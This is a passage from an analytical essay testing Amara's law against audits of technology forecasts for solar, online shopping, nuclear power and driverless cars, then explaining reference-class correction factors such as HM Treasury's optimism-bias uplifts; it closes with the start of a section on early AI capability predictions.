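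The audit may also have come too early. The 2001 list had more large markets than the later ones, which suggests that some technologies on the later lists were still growing. Language models have since made natural language processing a far bigger business than it was in 2015. Funk replies that a forecast is of little use if it takes more than 10 or 15 years to come true. That may be true for someone deciding what to fund, but Amara's law is partly about those later years.

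Funk thinks the magazine's omissions are a bigger failure than the small markets for the technologies it did list. He names eight technologies it never listed that each had sales above $10 billion in 2015, including smartphones at $400 billion and cloud computing at $175 billion. But he found them by searching the business press for successes, which the editors couldn't do in 2003. A fairer test would start with all the technologies the editors could have listed. Few of those would have reached $10 billion, so four out of its 33 may be much better than chance.

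He also calls the magazine's record worse than that of Kahn and Wiener, whose predictions succeeded more than 40% of the time. The comparison is unfair because reviewers counted an innovation Kahn and Wiener predicted as a success if it had arrived, whereas one predicted by *Technology Review* had to earn $10 billion a year.

Funk argues that the editors chose fields of research, such as metabolomics, instead of products people would buy because they consulted university scientists. The technologies that did become large depended on rapid improvements in chips and the internet. This agrees with Albright's finding that forecasts about computing did best, but Funk developed the explanation after he knew which technologies had succeeded. He proposes testing it on new forecasts.

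The marketing scholar Steven Schnaars reviewed past forecasts of growth markets in *Megamistakes* (1989) and came to a similar view. He argued that forecasters were too impressed by new technology and thought too little about whether customers would want it at the price.

### Effects that nobody can score

Sales are an imperfect measure of a technology's effect, but people who predict social or economic effects often give no measure at all. The choice of unit can decide whether a forecast was too low. Suppose the world installs four times as much solar capacity as a forecaster expected, at a quarter of the expected cost per watt. The forecaster underestimated capacity by a factor of four but got spending right. If the forecaster had predicted only that solar power would be "transformative", an auditor could argue either that the forecast was too low or that it was right.

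The effect of a technology is also the difference between the world with it and a world without it, and nobody can observe the world without it. Without smartphones, people would have spent some of that $400 billion on ordinary phones, cameras and music players. An auditor has to estimate how much, and that estimate could determine whether a forecast is judged too high or too low.

Forecasters also rarely state a maximum size for an effect, so an auditor can't tell whether it has finished growing. For these reasons, audits of magnitude forecasts mostly cover costs, capacities and sales. A correction factor taken from these audits may not apply to broader effects, such as changes in how people work.

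### What happens when people choose successes

There are few audits of broad effects, so people who believe that long-run effects exceed forecasts rely mainly on famous examples. Choosing only successes makes unbiased long-run forecasts look too low, as the example of the ten inventions showed. It can also make short-run forecasts look too high, which is the other half of Amara's law.

Suppose forecasters predict that 16 technologies will be the same size as each other at every date. In each five-year period, a technology either doubles or halves relative to its forecast, with equal probability. Four periods allow 16 different sequences, and each happens to one technology. After 20 years, one technology is 16 times its forecast size, four are four times their forecast size, six match their forecasts, four are a quarter of their forecast size, and one is a sixteenth. The average magnitude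 error is zero at every horizon.

The table gives actual size divided by forecast size. The "typical" figures are geometric means, which correspond to the average magnitude error.

| Years ahead | All 16, typical | Five biggest successes, typical | One success that started slowly | All 16, combined size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 1 | 2.3 | 1 | 1.6 |
| 15 | 1 | 3.5 | 2 | 2.0 |
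| 20 | 1 | 5.3 | 4 | 2.4 |

A writer who remembers only the five biggest successes will think that forecasters expected too little, and that they underestimated more the further they looked ahead. Such selective memory produces the long-run underestimation in Amara's law but not the short-run overestimation, because forecasts for these five were typically too low from the start.

One of the five, however, halved in its first period and then doubled three times. Its forecast was too high after five years, right after ten and too low by a factor of four after twenty, as Amara's law describes. Anyone looking for a great technology that people once dismissed as hype will choose this one. Another of the 16 doubled first and then halved three times, so its forecast was too low at first and too high later, but anyone looking for technologies that changed the world will overlook it.

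The last column shows how the common claim could be partly right. Doubling adds more than halving takes away, so the combined size of all 16 technologies exceeds the combined forecast, and the gap widens with time. An investor who owned a share of every technology would end up with 2.4 times the predicted total, even though the forecasters were right about the typical technology. Someone planning for a single technology has no reason to raise its median forecast, but should allow for a small chance that it becomes enormous.

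The audits don't show the pattern in Amara's law. Solar forecasts were too low even in the short run. PV Tech reports, for instance, that between 2019 and 2021 the research firm BloombergNEF raised its forecast for 2021 solar installations from 124–157 GW to 160–209 GW. Most of *Technology Review*'s choices were still small after 10 to 14 years, and cost forecasts based on trends were slightly too optimistic at the longest horizons.

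Solar power is also a famous success, and its forecasts get attention because they were so wrong. Hannam (2026), in *Reality keeps surprising the IEA*, reports that a book has been written on how consistently the IEA underestimated it. Other energy technologies have disappointed. Way and colleagues note that the cost of capturing carbon dioxide from power plants has shown no promising fall in 50 years. Farmer and Lafond note that extending the growth of nuclear power in 1980 would have led people to expect far more of it than we would now.

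## Whether the same forecasts come too early and too small

According to Amara's law, the same forecaster expects too much of a technology at a near date and too little at a distant one. The audits of dates and the audits of sizes mostly used different forecasts, so even if each had found the bias the law predicts, they couldn't show that the same people made both errors.

If 60% of forecasts are too high after five years and 60% of the same forecasts are too low after twenty, as few as 20% might follow Amara's law. The other 80% could split evenly between forecasts that are too high at both dates and forecasts that are too low at both. Raising all the long-run forecasts because most were too low would then make 40% of them worse.

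Using the law to correct a forecast takes four premises:

1. Technologies' short-run effects fall short of the forecasts.
2. Their long-run effects exceed the forecasts.
3. The same forecasters make both errors about the same technologies.
4. A forecaster can tell in advance that the pattern will apply.

### The evidence for each premise

In some fields, short-run effects do turn out smaller than forecast. Examples are cultured meat and videotex, a two-way service that showed pages of text on a screen at home. In the early 1980s, companies forecast that 4 to 25 million American households would subscribe to videotex by 1990, but about a million did.

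Early forecasters of internet shopping made the opposite mistake. Elon University's database of predictions records that in 1995 the research firm Jupiter Communications expected online consumer sales of $3.1 billion in 1998, and its rival Forrester expected $2.3 billion. The journalist Evan Schwartz put the actual figure above $13 billion. ClickZ's *Online Sales Account for 1 Percent of Retail Sales* gives the Census Bureau's estimate as $7.7 billion, which is still about two and a half times the higher forecast.

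The belief that long-run effects exceed forecasts rests mainly on famous successes. In Digitopoly, Greenstein gives the example of the commercial internet of 2025, which he says nobody in 1995 could have designed because the necessary knowledge wasn't all in one place. This example doesn't show that forecasts were too small, because if nobody could foresee that internet, nobody published a forecast of its size.

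Greenstein also gives the main argument that the same people make both errors, since he blames both on technologists' neglect of the economy. But he names no technologist who made both. The best-known underestimate of the internet came from an economist, Paul Krugman, and it was too low at both dates he gave. He compared the internet's impact by 2005 with the fax machine's. According to Ridley, he also predicted in 1998 that the phrase "information economy" would sound silly within ten years.

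The weakest premise is that a forecaster can recognise the pattern in advance. Elton (1991), in *Forecasting the Demand for New Broadband Services*, notes that some standard methods assume a new service will succeed. One of them projects the service's sales from the early growth of older products, all of which had found customers. Such a method can give only an upper limit on demand, and Elton thinks a forecaster's main task is to estimate the chance of any significant demand.

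Knowing Amara's law doesn't seem to help much either. In 1982 the Institute for the Future, which Amara led, published a study of home information services for the National Science Foundation. Its best estimate was that close to 40% of American households could be using teletext, a one-way relative of videotex, by the early 1990s (Walton, 1982, *Video Merger of Home and School Is Envisioned*). Teletext never came into general use in the United States. The Pew Research Center was later impressed by how much else the study got right, given that it had picked the wrong technology.

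That outcome is hard to score. Elton observes that many failed services eventually succeed in some modified form, much later than expected. If an auditor counts the web as a modified form of teletext, the institute was too early, but if only teletext counts, its forecast was far too large. AT&T's forecast for its Picturephone is hard to score for the same reason. In the 1960s the company expected a million of these video telephones to be in use by 1980 and two million by 1985, but hardly anyone used one in either year. An auditor who counts today's video calls could classify this failure as an example of Amara's law.

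### A test of both errors together

To test the law, an auditor would need forecasters who each predicted the same quantity for both a near date and a distant one, and would have to include technologies that failed in the sample. A product that sold nothing has no finite magnitude error, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. The auditor would need a rule for these cases, such as recording only that the forecast was too high.

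Before scoring a forecast, we also have to settle the definition of the quantity it predicts. *E-Commerce Revenues to Top $1.2 Trillion By 2002* (Nicholls, 1998) reported a forecast of all revenue generated on the web. Seven months later, another firm forecast $35.3 billion of online shopping for the same year. The two forecasters may not have disagreed much, since they were counting different things.

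The auditor would then measure the magnitude error at each date and the timing error at each forecast level, and sort the forecasts into four groups: too high at both dates, too low at both, too high then too low, and too low then too high. Only forecasts that are too high then too low follow Amara's law. Luck should produce about as many switches in one direction as in the other. If forecasts for 20 unrelated technologies switched, luck alone would make at least 15 of them switch in Amara's direction only about 2% of the time. Ten forecasts of the same technology would count as little more than one, because that technology's progress affects the errors in all ten.

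Nobody appears to have published this test. Mullins found no trend with forecast horizon, but he pooled forecasts by different people about different things. *Forecasting consumer adoption of information technology and services* (Klopfenstein, 1989) examines which assumptions were right in a collection of forecasts for videocassette recorders and videodisc players. Klopfenstein noted that there was little research on past technology forecasts. For a few technologies, however, forecasters published figures for several dates and someone recorded the outcome.

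### Online shopping

Forecasters of online shopping in the 1990s gave exact amounts, and the Census Bureau has measured American online retail sales since the end of 1999. The table compares forecasts by Forrester and Jupiter with yearly totals from the bureau's *E-Commerce Retail Sales* (2024). The forecasts come from Richtmyer's *Online sales on the rise* (2000), InternetNews' *Study* and Forrester's *The Web And Web-Enabled Devices Will Generate $269 Billion In Sales*.

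| Forecast | Expected sales | Actual sales | Magnitude error | Timing error (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forrester, 1997, for 2000 | $7.2 billion | $27.4 billion | +1.34 | −2 |
| Jupiter, 1997, for 2000 | $15.6 billion | $27.4 billion | +0.56 | −1 |
| Forrester, 1999, for 2004 | $184 billion | $72.4 billion | −0.93 | +7 |
| Jupiter, 2000, for 2003 | $86.3 billion | $56.9 billion | −0.42 | +2 |
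| Forrester, 2000, for 2003 | $143.8 billion | $56.9 billion | −0.93 | +6 |
| Forrester, 2000, for 2005 | $269 billion | $91.1 billion | −1.08 | +9 |

All six forecasts looked three to five years ahead, so the horizon can't explain why the first two were too low and the rest too high. The difference was the year in which the analysts made them. Jupiter's director of forecasting, Vipul Patel, told Richtmyer that the firm had always tried to be sober and conservative, and that heavy marketing by internet companies had then pushed sales above its 1997 forecast. Sales more than doubled between 1998 and 1999. In 1999 Forrester expected growth to slow to an average of 56% a year, but it slowed to about 33%.

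The analysts may have counted more sales than the Census Bureau did. InternetNews' *Gov's E-Commerce Stats Surging* reports that the official series leaves out online travel. Forrester's estimate for 2000 was $38.8 billion, about 1.4 times the official total. If the same ratio held later, Forrester's 1999 forecast for 2004 was still 1.8 times too high, but its timing error falls from seven years to three.

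Some of these analysts forecast more than one year at a time, so their forecasts allow a small version of the joint test. In November 1998, eMarketer expected worldwide online shopping to reach $14.8 billion in 2000 and $35.3 billion in 2002 (Cox, 1998, *Report Forecasts 784% Increase in Online Shopping Revenues*). American sales alone exceeded both figures, so the forecast was too low for both years. Forrester's 1999 forecast was slightly too high for that year and much too high for 2004. Jupiter's August 2000 forecast was almost exactly right for that year and too high for 2003. None of the three forecasts was too high for the earlier year and too low for the later one, but none extended far enough ahead to test what Amara meant by the long run.

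The growth of online shopping doesn't show that the enthusiasts of 1999 expected too little in the long run. Americans spent $340.2 billion online in the second quarter of 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Quarterly Retail E-Commerce Sales* (2026), which is more than Forrester had forecast for the whole of 2005. But if sales had reached the $184 billion that Forrester forecast for 2004, they would have needed to grow by only 9.5% a year to reach the 2026 level. Anyone who accepted the 2004 forecast and expected faster growth than that after 2004 would have overestimated 2026 sales as well.

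The internet's other effects could still fit the law. Forecasters published numerical forecasts for online shopping but fewer for areas such as social media, where they may have missed more.

### Nuclear power

Nuclear power gives a longer record. In 1954 Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, spoke of electricity "too cheap to meter", which is too vague to score. In about 1967 Glenn Seaborg, a later chairman, told the public radio network NER that American nuclear capacity should pass 10 gigawatts by 1970 and 100 by 1980, and reach around 700 by 2000. The National Academies put American capacity at 52 gigawatts around 1980, so Seaborg's forecast for that year was about twice the actual figure. His forecast for 2000 was much further off, since even at the end of 2006 the whole world had only 370 gigawatts, according to *Nuclear power worldwide* (2007).

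Forecasts for the whole world were no better. Goodman and Krymm's *Nuclear Power Growth and Fuel Requirements, 1975-2000* gives the International Atomic Energy Agency's most likely forecast, as of 1974, for world nuclear capacity as 255 gigawatts in 1980, 663 in 1985, 1,350 in 1990 and 3,600 in 2000. The forecast for 2000 was about ten times too high, a magnitude error of roughly −2.3. Capacity was still only 371.5 gigawatts at the end of 2023, according to Power Technology, so the forecast for 1985 has a timing error of at least 38 years.

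Goodman and Krymm discussed construction delays, licensing, financing and public opposition at length, whereas Greenstein's account would suggest that these forecasters had simply overlooked friction. They also calculated that nuclear fuel would cost a quarter as much as oil for the same electricity, but they underestimated how far the obstacles would outweigh that advantage.

Goodman and Krymm also listed earlier forecasts of American capacity in 1980, and remarked that these had depended on how optimistic the forecaster was and when the forecast was made. The table compares some of them with the 52 gigawatts the country had around then.

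| Year of forecast | Capacity expected in 1980 (gigawatts) | Magnitude error |
|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 40 | +0.26 |
| 1964 | 75 | −0.37 |
| 1966 | 95 | −0.60 |
| 1967 | 145 | −1.03 |
| 1970 | 150 | −1.06 |
| 1972 | 132 | −0.93 |
| 1974 | 102 | −0.67 |

The oldest forecast was the most accurate. The 18-year forecast was too low and all the shorter ones were too high. This pattern resembles Amara's law, but no single forecaster made both errors. Officials raised their figures as orders for new plants came in, and Resources' *Atomic Power Plants* reported as early as 1967 that the top of each official range tended to become the bottom of the next.

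After the boom ended, forecasters overcorrected. A US government review of its own past energy outlooks for 2000, described in Nuclear Engineering International, found that the forecasts for oil, gas and renewable energy had generally been too high, while those for nuclear power had been too low, even as late as 1999. The International Atomic Energy Agency's projections have swung similarly, falling every year from 2010 to 2014, according to an IAEA report, and rising every year from 2021 to 2025, according to Foro Nuclear's *IAEA increases its nuclear growth projections*.

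The agency raised its projections again in 2026, according to the World Nuclear Association's *IEA Scenarios and the Outlook for Nuclear Power*. The agency's high projection for 2050 is now a little over 1,000 gigawatts, less than a third of what it forecast in 1974 for 2000. The 1974 forecast would therefore still be far too high even if its date were moved from 2000 to 2050.

### Self-driving cars

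Self-driving cars have arrived later than some companies predicted, but it is too soon to test the second half of Amara's law, that people underestimate a technology's long-run effects. In 2016 Ford said it would have a fully driverless car in commercial ride service by 2021, and in 2019 Tesla's Elon Musk predicted more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Neither prediction came true. But Google's sister company Waymo had opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix by the end of 2020, and by 2026 driverless taxis were carrying paying passengers in several American and Chinese cities.

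Driverless taxis therefore arrived about when Ford had promised them, although from another company. The disappointment was mainly that there were so few. A few hundred robotaxis in a city show that the capability exists, but according to Ridley, people had been promising that lorry and taxi drivers would soon be redundant. Adding years to the forecast date of the first driverless service would not have corrected this overestimate of the effect.

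### How general the pattern is

| Forecasts | Nearer date | Later date |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power, 1967 and 1974 | Too high | Too high |
| Picturephone, 1960s | Too high | Too high |
| Online shopping, 1998 | Too low | Too low |
| Online shopping, 1999 | Too high | Too high |
| Solar power, 2010s | Too low | Too low |
| Self-driving cars, 2016–2019 | Too high | Not yet known |

No forecast in the table is known to follow Amara's law. The cases can't show how rare the pattern is, because there are few of them and most are well known for how they turned out. But nuclear power shows that long-run forecasts of a major technology can be too high by a factor of ten, and solar power shows that short-run forecasts can be too low.

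Restricting the law to technologies that succeed and keep growing would exclude nuclear power and the Picturephone, and would make the long-run claim almost true by definition. The short-run claim would still be wrong for solar power and online shopping, which both succeeded although forecasters at first expected too little of them. Even among successes, the law holds only if enthusiasts overshoot early, and whether they do seems to depend on what has just happened. Forrester's forecasts of online sales were too low before sales took off and too high afterwards.

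People's choice of examples probably explains much of the law's appeal. Someone can support both halves of the law by comparing today's internet with an enthusiast's forecast from 1999 and a sceptic's from 1998, even if neither forecaster made both errors. Some forecasters may have made both errors about effects that nobody measured, such as how the internet would change politics or friendship, and an audit of sales and capacities would miss those errors.

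The law would be hard to use even if it held for every successful technology. Suppose each technology that succeeds ends up four times as large as forecast, and each one that fails ends up at zero. If a new technology has a 20% chance of succeeding, its expected size is 0.8 times the forecast, so the forecaster should lower the forecast. Raising it makes sense only if the chance of success is above 25%, and the law doesn't provide a way to estimate that chance.

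## Computing separate corrections from a reference class

Forecasters can use the errors of similar past forecasts to estimate how much to change a new one, which Amara's law doesn't specify. The past cases are called a reference class, and the number by which the forecaster multiplies the new duration or size is called a correction factor. For example, if similar projects typically took 1.2 times as long as planned, a planner would change a five-year schedule to six years.

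### The planning fallacy and the outside view

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described the planning fallacy in 1979. People underestimate how long a task will take even though they know that similar tasks took longer in the past, as *Backward planning* explains. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) asked students how long they would need to finish a thesis. The students predicted 33.9 days on average and took 55.5, or 1.6 times as long, according to the Changing Minds page *Planning fallacy*.

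A planner who estimates how long a project will take by thinking through its steps is taking what Kahneman and the business scholar Dan Lovallo called the inside view. A planner who takes the outside view asks how long similar projects took. In his essay *Planning Fallacy*, Eliezer Yudkowsky warns that the answer will sound "hideously long" and won't account for anything special about the project, but he advises planners to believe it anyway.

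Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, turned the outside view into a procedure called reference-class forecasting. The planner ranks the errors of similar past projects by size, then adds an uplift to the new estimate, a percentage large enough to have covered a chosen share of those errors. Britain's Department for Transport adopted the method with Flyvbjerg's *Procedures for Dealing with Optimism Bias in Transport Planning* (2004). In *From Nobel Prize to project management*, he describes an early use of the method on a planned tram line in Edinburgh.

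The consultancy Oxford Global Projects updated the department's evidence in *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals* (2020), comparing the forecasts in each project's final business case with the results. The table gives the median error and, in brackets, the error that four in five projects did not exceed.

| Project type | Cost | Duration | Benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
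| Rail | +19% (+60%) | +20% (+61%) | −30% (−64%) |
| Roads | +16% (+47%) | +11% (+57%) | −7% (−35%) |
| Bridges and tunnels | +20% (+62%) | +4% (+40%) | −14% (−47%) |
| Buildings | +13% (+84%) | +5% (+68%) | −4% (−48%) |
| IT | 0% (+50%) | 0% (+58%) | 0% (−85%) |

In *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects*, Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo (2009) call cost overruns of 50% common. In these figures, about one in five transport projects went that far over. The median IT project met its budget, but a few cost so much more than planned that the average overrun was 42%. A median correction factor of 1 doesn't reflect that risk, so a planner also needs to know the spread.

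Planners may underestimate because they fool themselves or because a low estimate helps a project win approval. The correction can work in either case, as long as the new planner has the same habits as the earlier ones.

Oxford Global Projects reviewed studies of the method, including one of 420 building projects in Turkey, and concluded that it gives more accurate forecasts than conventional estimating. The consultancy isn't neutral, because it runs the database behind the transport figures. It also cites samples of nine and ten offshore wind farms in which the method made projects more likely to finish on time and on budget. This evidence is weaker, because a project can finish on budget simply because the budget was generous.

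### The Treasury's separate uplifts

The British government already corrects time and cost separately. Under *The Green Book* (2026), HM Treasury's guide to judging proposals, officials must raise their estimates of costs and timeframes and lower their estimates of benefits. They should base the size of each adjustment on their organisation's past errors. If they have no such record, they can use the standard uplifts in HM Treasury's *Optimism Bias*.

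These uplifts come from the *Review of Large Public Procurement in the UK* (2002), in which the engineering consultancy Mott MacDonald compared plans and results for 50 large public projects. The table lists the recommended starting uplifts beside the study's average overruns.

| Project type | Duration uplift | Average in study | Capital-cost uplift | Average in study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard buildings | 4% | 4% | 24% | 24% |
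| Non-standard buildings | 39% | 39% | 51% | 51% |
| Standard civil engineering | 20% | 34% | 44% | 44% |
| Non-standard civil engineering | 25% | 15% | 66% | 66% |
| Equipment and development | 54% | 54% | 200% | 214% |

The ratio of the cost uplift to the duration uplift varies widely. It is 6 for standard buildings but only 1.3 for non-standard buildings, so using a single percentage for both cost and duration would fit few of these projects. The Treasury once used an even cruder correction, an implicit allowance for risk in its 6% discount rate, the yearly rate at which officials marked down future costs and benefits. Mott MacDonald objected that raising the rate to allow for optimism would treat different risks alike and favour projects whose costs came late.

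Planners start with the full uplift and reduce it as they deal with the causes of overruns. In HM Treasury's example, planners expect a specialist hospital to cost £100 million and take 28 months to build. The full uplifts raise these estimates to £151 million and 39 months. The planners then restrict the contract to experienced builders, choose a proven design, and study the site and future demand. They also improve the business case, which sets out the project's purpose and scope.

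Each cause accounts for a share of the uplift, and the planners judge how much of that cause they have removed. A poor business case, for instance, accounts for 23% of the cost uplift, so fixing 40% of that problem reduces the uplift by 9.2% of its original size. All the measures together remove about 24% of each uplift, leaving uplifts of 39% for cost and 30% for duration. The new estimates are 36 months and £139 million, plus about £0.9 million for the measures themselves. Before the planners reduce the uplifts, someone independent should check that they have dealt with the causes.

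HM Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026) calculates the reduction in pounds instead. A £100 million non-standard engineering project starts with a £66 million uplift. Its planners spend £10 million to prevent a risk that would have cost £30 million, so the uplift falls to £36 million.

The two errors are related but not identical because they share only some of their causes. For non-standard buildings, a poor business case accounts for 22% of the duration uplift and 23% of the cost uplift. Political factors contribute only to the duration uplift (13%), and economic factors only to the cost uplift (13%). These shares are rough because Mott MacDonald got them by asking interviewees how much each cause contributed.

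The uplifts are also based on little evidence. Each category contains only a few of the fifty projects, and one project strongly affected the 214% uplift for equipment. The consultancy says it allowed for recent improvements in planning when it set the uplifts. That could explain why the duration uplift for standard civil engineering is lower than the recorded average, but not why the duration uplift for non-standard civil engineering is higher than its recorded average.

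The duration uplift also excludes delays before work begins. A project that starts and finishes two years late has no duration error, but it has a timing error of two years in the sense used for technology forecasts.

The Treasury's table has no uplift for benefits. Mott MacDonald found an average shortfall of only 2%, but some business cases didn't state the expected benefits, and the consultancy often had to rely on judgement. In Oxford Global Projects' data, which include actual passenger counts, the median railway fell 30% short of its forecast. This better evidence suggests that some projects need a large correction for benefits too.

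### Calculating the two factors

A forecaster should choose the reference class before seeing which correction factors it would give, and should include the failures. The past forecasts should also come from the same planning stage as the new one. For railways, Oxford Global Projects gives a median cost overrun of 19% at both the earliest and the last business case, but the overrun that four in five projects stay within drops from 121% to 60%. This suggests that early forecasts need a wider range but not a larger central correction. The drop is also exactly 61 percentage points for roads, bridges, buildings and IT, so the consultancy probably did not estimate it separately for each type.

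The next step is to divide the actual duration by the forecast duration, and the actual size by the forecast size, for every case. The table shows these ratios for five imaginary products.

| Product | Planned years to launch | Actual years | Duration ratio | First-year sales ÷ forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| B | 3 | 3.6 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| C | 2 | 2.6 | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| D | 2 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
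| E | 5 | 10 | 2.0 | 0.3 |

The median ratios are 1.3 for duration and 0.8 for size. If a company plans to launch a new product in three years and sell 1,000 in the first year, multiplying by these ratios changes the forecast to 3.9 years and 800 sales. The range of past ratios suggests a launch in three to six years and first-year sales of 300 to 1,000. If the past products had all been about a year late regardless of their planned duration, the forecaster should have added a year instead of multiplying.

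A product that hasn't launched still belongs in the reference class. If a sixth product is unfinished after twice its planned time, its duration ratio will be above 2.0, so the median of the six is 1.4 whatever its eventual launch date. Its first-year sales remain unknown. Mott MacDonald noticed that sponsors tended to abandon equipment and development projects when overruns reached 150%, so a class limited to completed projects would miss some of the worst ones.

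With only five cases, the medians could easily be a matter of luck. The forecaster should therefore move each factor part of the way back towards 1, which means no correction. A standard formula is

ln(factor to use) = n / (n + k) × ln(median ratio)

where n is the number of cases. The constant k is the variance of the logarithms of the ratios within a class, divided by the variance of typical factors between classes. It is large when projects of the same kind vary a lot and different kinds of project have similar medians. If k is 5, five cases get half weight, and the factors become 1.14 and 0.89. The new product's forecast is then 3.4 years and about 890 sales. Oxford Global Projects considers a class of fewer than 20 too small for proper use, whereas this formula lets a forecaster use a small class cautiously.

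Finally, the forecaster should keep each case's two ratios together. In the example, two of the five products took at least 1.5 times as long as planned, and the same two sold at most 0.6 times as much as forecast. A new product therefore has about a 40% chance of being that late and selling that little. Someone who treated the errors as independent would multiply 40% by 40% and get 16%, which understates the risk. Neither the Treasury's uplifts nor the transport table above keeps the ratios paired by case.

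The procedure can also include the planner's own knowledge. Oxford Global Projects' review found that combining the outside view with a detailed estimate was the most accurate approach overall. *Planning for the planning fallacy* likewise combines statistics with judgement to evaluate a project's cost, completion time and revenue.

### Counting one error twice

Two factors from the same reference class can describe the same error. Suppose forecasters expect a quantity to double every year, from 1 now to 16 in year four, but everything takes 1.5 times as long. The quantity then doubles every 18 months and in year four stands at

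2^(4/1.5) = 6.3

The ratio of actual to forecast size is 6.3/16, or 0.40. A class of such cases would give a duration factor of 1.5 and a size factor of 0.40. If a forecaster applies both to an identical new forecast, the longer duration lowers the year-four figure from 16 to 6.3, which is the right answer, and the size factor then lowers it too far, to 2.5.

| Year | Forecast | Actual, and forecast with the duration factor only | Forecast with the size factor only | Forecast with both factors |
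|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 16 | 6.3 | 6.3 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 64 | 16 | 25 | 6.3 |
| 8 | 256 | 40 | 102 | 16 |

Using both factors also gives the wrong dates. The quantity reaches 16 in year six, but the doubly corrected forecast puts this in year eight. The duration factor alone is correct at every date, whereas the size factor alone is correct in year four but 2.5 times too high by year eight, because the gap between the original forecast and reality keeps growing.

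After correcting the timing, a forecaster should correct the size only for the error that remains at equal stages of development. In the example, the actual stage in year six matches the forecast stage in year four. The quantity is 16 at both, so the ratio of actual to forecast is 1 and the size needs no correction. If the actual quantity in year six were only 12, and the forecaster knew from other evidence that the stages matched, the ratio would be 0.75 and the forecaster should make both corrections.

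To separate delay from shortfall, the forecaster needs independent evidence of the technology's stage of development, such as a launch date. Without it, any mixture of the two could explain why a steadily growing quantity is below its forecast. If growth has levelled off, comparing the actual ceiling with the forecast ceiling measures the shortfall without the effect of the delay. If there is neither such evidence nor a ceiling, the forecaster should make only one correction, preferably with the factor that varies least between near and distant dates.

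Oxford Global Projects largely avoids double counting by measuring benefits in a project's first year of operation. Suppose planners expect a railway to open in five years and carry ten million passengers in its first year. Correcting for the median errors changes the forecast to six years and seven million passengers. Both corrections are justified because the seven million already refers to the first year after the later opening. If the consultancy had counted passengers in the year each line was due to open, it would have recorded zero for many late lines. When early figures were missing, however, it used figures from up to five years after opening.

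The consultancy removed the effect of inflation from its cost figures, so a late project doesn't look more expensive just because prices rose. The figures still include the cost of keeping workers on site for longer. The Treasury's cost uplifts include it too, so a planner who adds 51% to the cost of an unusual building shouldn't add the wages for the extra months separately.

### Choosing between reference classes

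Critics of the method point out that most projects belong to several classes with very different correction factors. HM Treasury puts "high technology facilities" under non-standard buildings and "leading edge projects" under equipment and development. A £100 million laboratory could fit either description, and its corrected cost would be £151 million as a non-standard building or £300 million as equipment and development.

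The choice of reference class can also determine whether a forecast is corrected at all. Oxford Global Projects gives a median schedule overrun of 51% for British IT projects, based on 36 cases, and 0% for IT projects worldwide, based on 1,318. A British planner with a 24-month schedule could therefore expect the project to take about 36 months or 24, depending on the class used. The data don't show whether a project's country matters more than its type.

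A forecaster can test whether two classes differ before separating them. The consultancy found no significant difference between bridges and tunnels in cost, duration or benefits, so it combined them. But a test on few cases can easily miss a real difference. The median benefit shortfall was 4% for 14 British railways and 30% for railways worldwide, yet the difference was not quite statistically significant. The consultancy recommends using the international figure until more British data are available.

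Another option is to blend the classes with the formula for small samples. Written as factors, the five duration medians in the table of project types range from 1.00 to 1.20 and typically differ from 1 by about 10%. Individual British IT projects vary far more. Estimating their spread from the published median and 80th percentile gives a k of about 31, so the 36 British cases get a little over half the weight. The blended factor is about 1.25, which turns 24 months into 30. This estimate is rough because overruns don't follow a neat statistical curve, but it is easier to defend than either extreme.

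Blending still requires judgement about which classes to consider. A forecaster should show the result for each plausible class. If some classes suggest a later date and others an earlier one, widening the range makes more sense than moving the median.

### Planners, outsiders and earlier corrections

A correction based on planners' own projects may not suit an outsider's prediction about a whole field. The planning fallacy concerns people's own tasks, and a government building a railway needs to know when that railway will open, but a technology forecaster often wants to know when anyone will succeed. Suppose ten firms each plan to finish a device in four years, and each independently takes between four and eight, with every duration in that range equally likely. The average firm takes six years, 1.5 times as long as planned. The first firm to finish takes 4.4 years on average, so the correction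 factor for the field is only 1.1.

Driverless taxis followed this pattern when Waymo opened a service at about the time Ford had promised one. Audits of forecasts about whole fields have also found that the predicted developments run late less consistently than large projects do. Construction uplifts are therefore a poor default for such forecasts. Outsiders' past forecasts about similar fields make a better reference class, even if there are fewer of them.

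Mott MacDonald warns against applying its uplifts directly to projects with a large research element, because the research may fail. Ordinary construction mostly doesn't carry this risk, so a forecaster should estimate the chance of failure separately for an invention.

Forecasters may also have corrected their estimates already. Suppose planners estimate that a project will cost £100 million, add £15 million for surprises and publish a budget of £115 million. The project ends up costing £120 million. The factor is 1.20 for the original estimate but only 1.04 for the budget. Multiplying the published budget by 1.20 would give £138 million, £18 million more than the project cost.

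The Department for Transport's *Rail infrastructure optimism bias covering note* warns that an optimism level of 20% need not mean planners underestimated the final cost by 20%, because the measure excludes the money they set aside for surprises. Once the department included existing uplifts and allowances, rail costs exceeded estimates by only 7% on average.

The remedy is to calculate past errors from the same kind of figure the forecaster now wants to correct, such as a first estimate or a published budget. Outsiders can't always tell which adjustments a published date or size already includes, especially informal ones, but they can at least compare the forecaster's most recent completed predictions with the actual results. If the two are close, applying an older correction factor would probably make the new forecast worse.

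## The record of forecasts of AI capabilities

The first AI researchers expected major advances too soon. In 1957 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who had written some of the earliest AI programs, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat the reigning champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, about 30 years late. In 1965 Simon wrote that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years, a forecast now 41 years overdue. Marvin Minsky of MIT wrote in 1967 that researchers would substantially solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence "within a generation". That deadline is too vague to score exactly, but it was also too early.

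Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 dated predictions of human-level AI in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). More than a third of the forecasters expected it 15 to 25 years after they made the prediction, and the experts' dates were much like the non-experts'.

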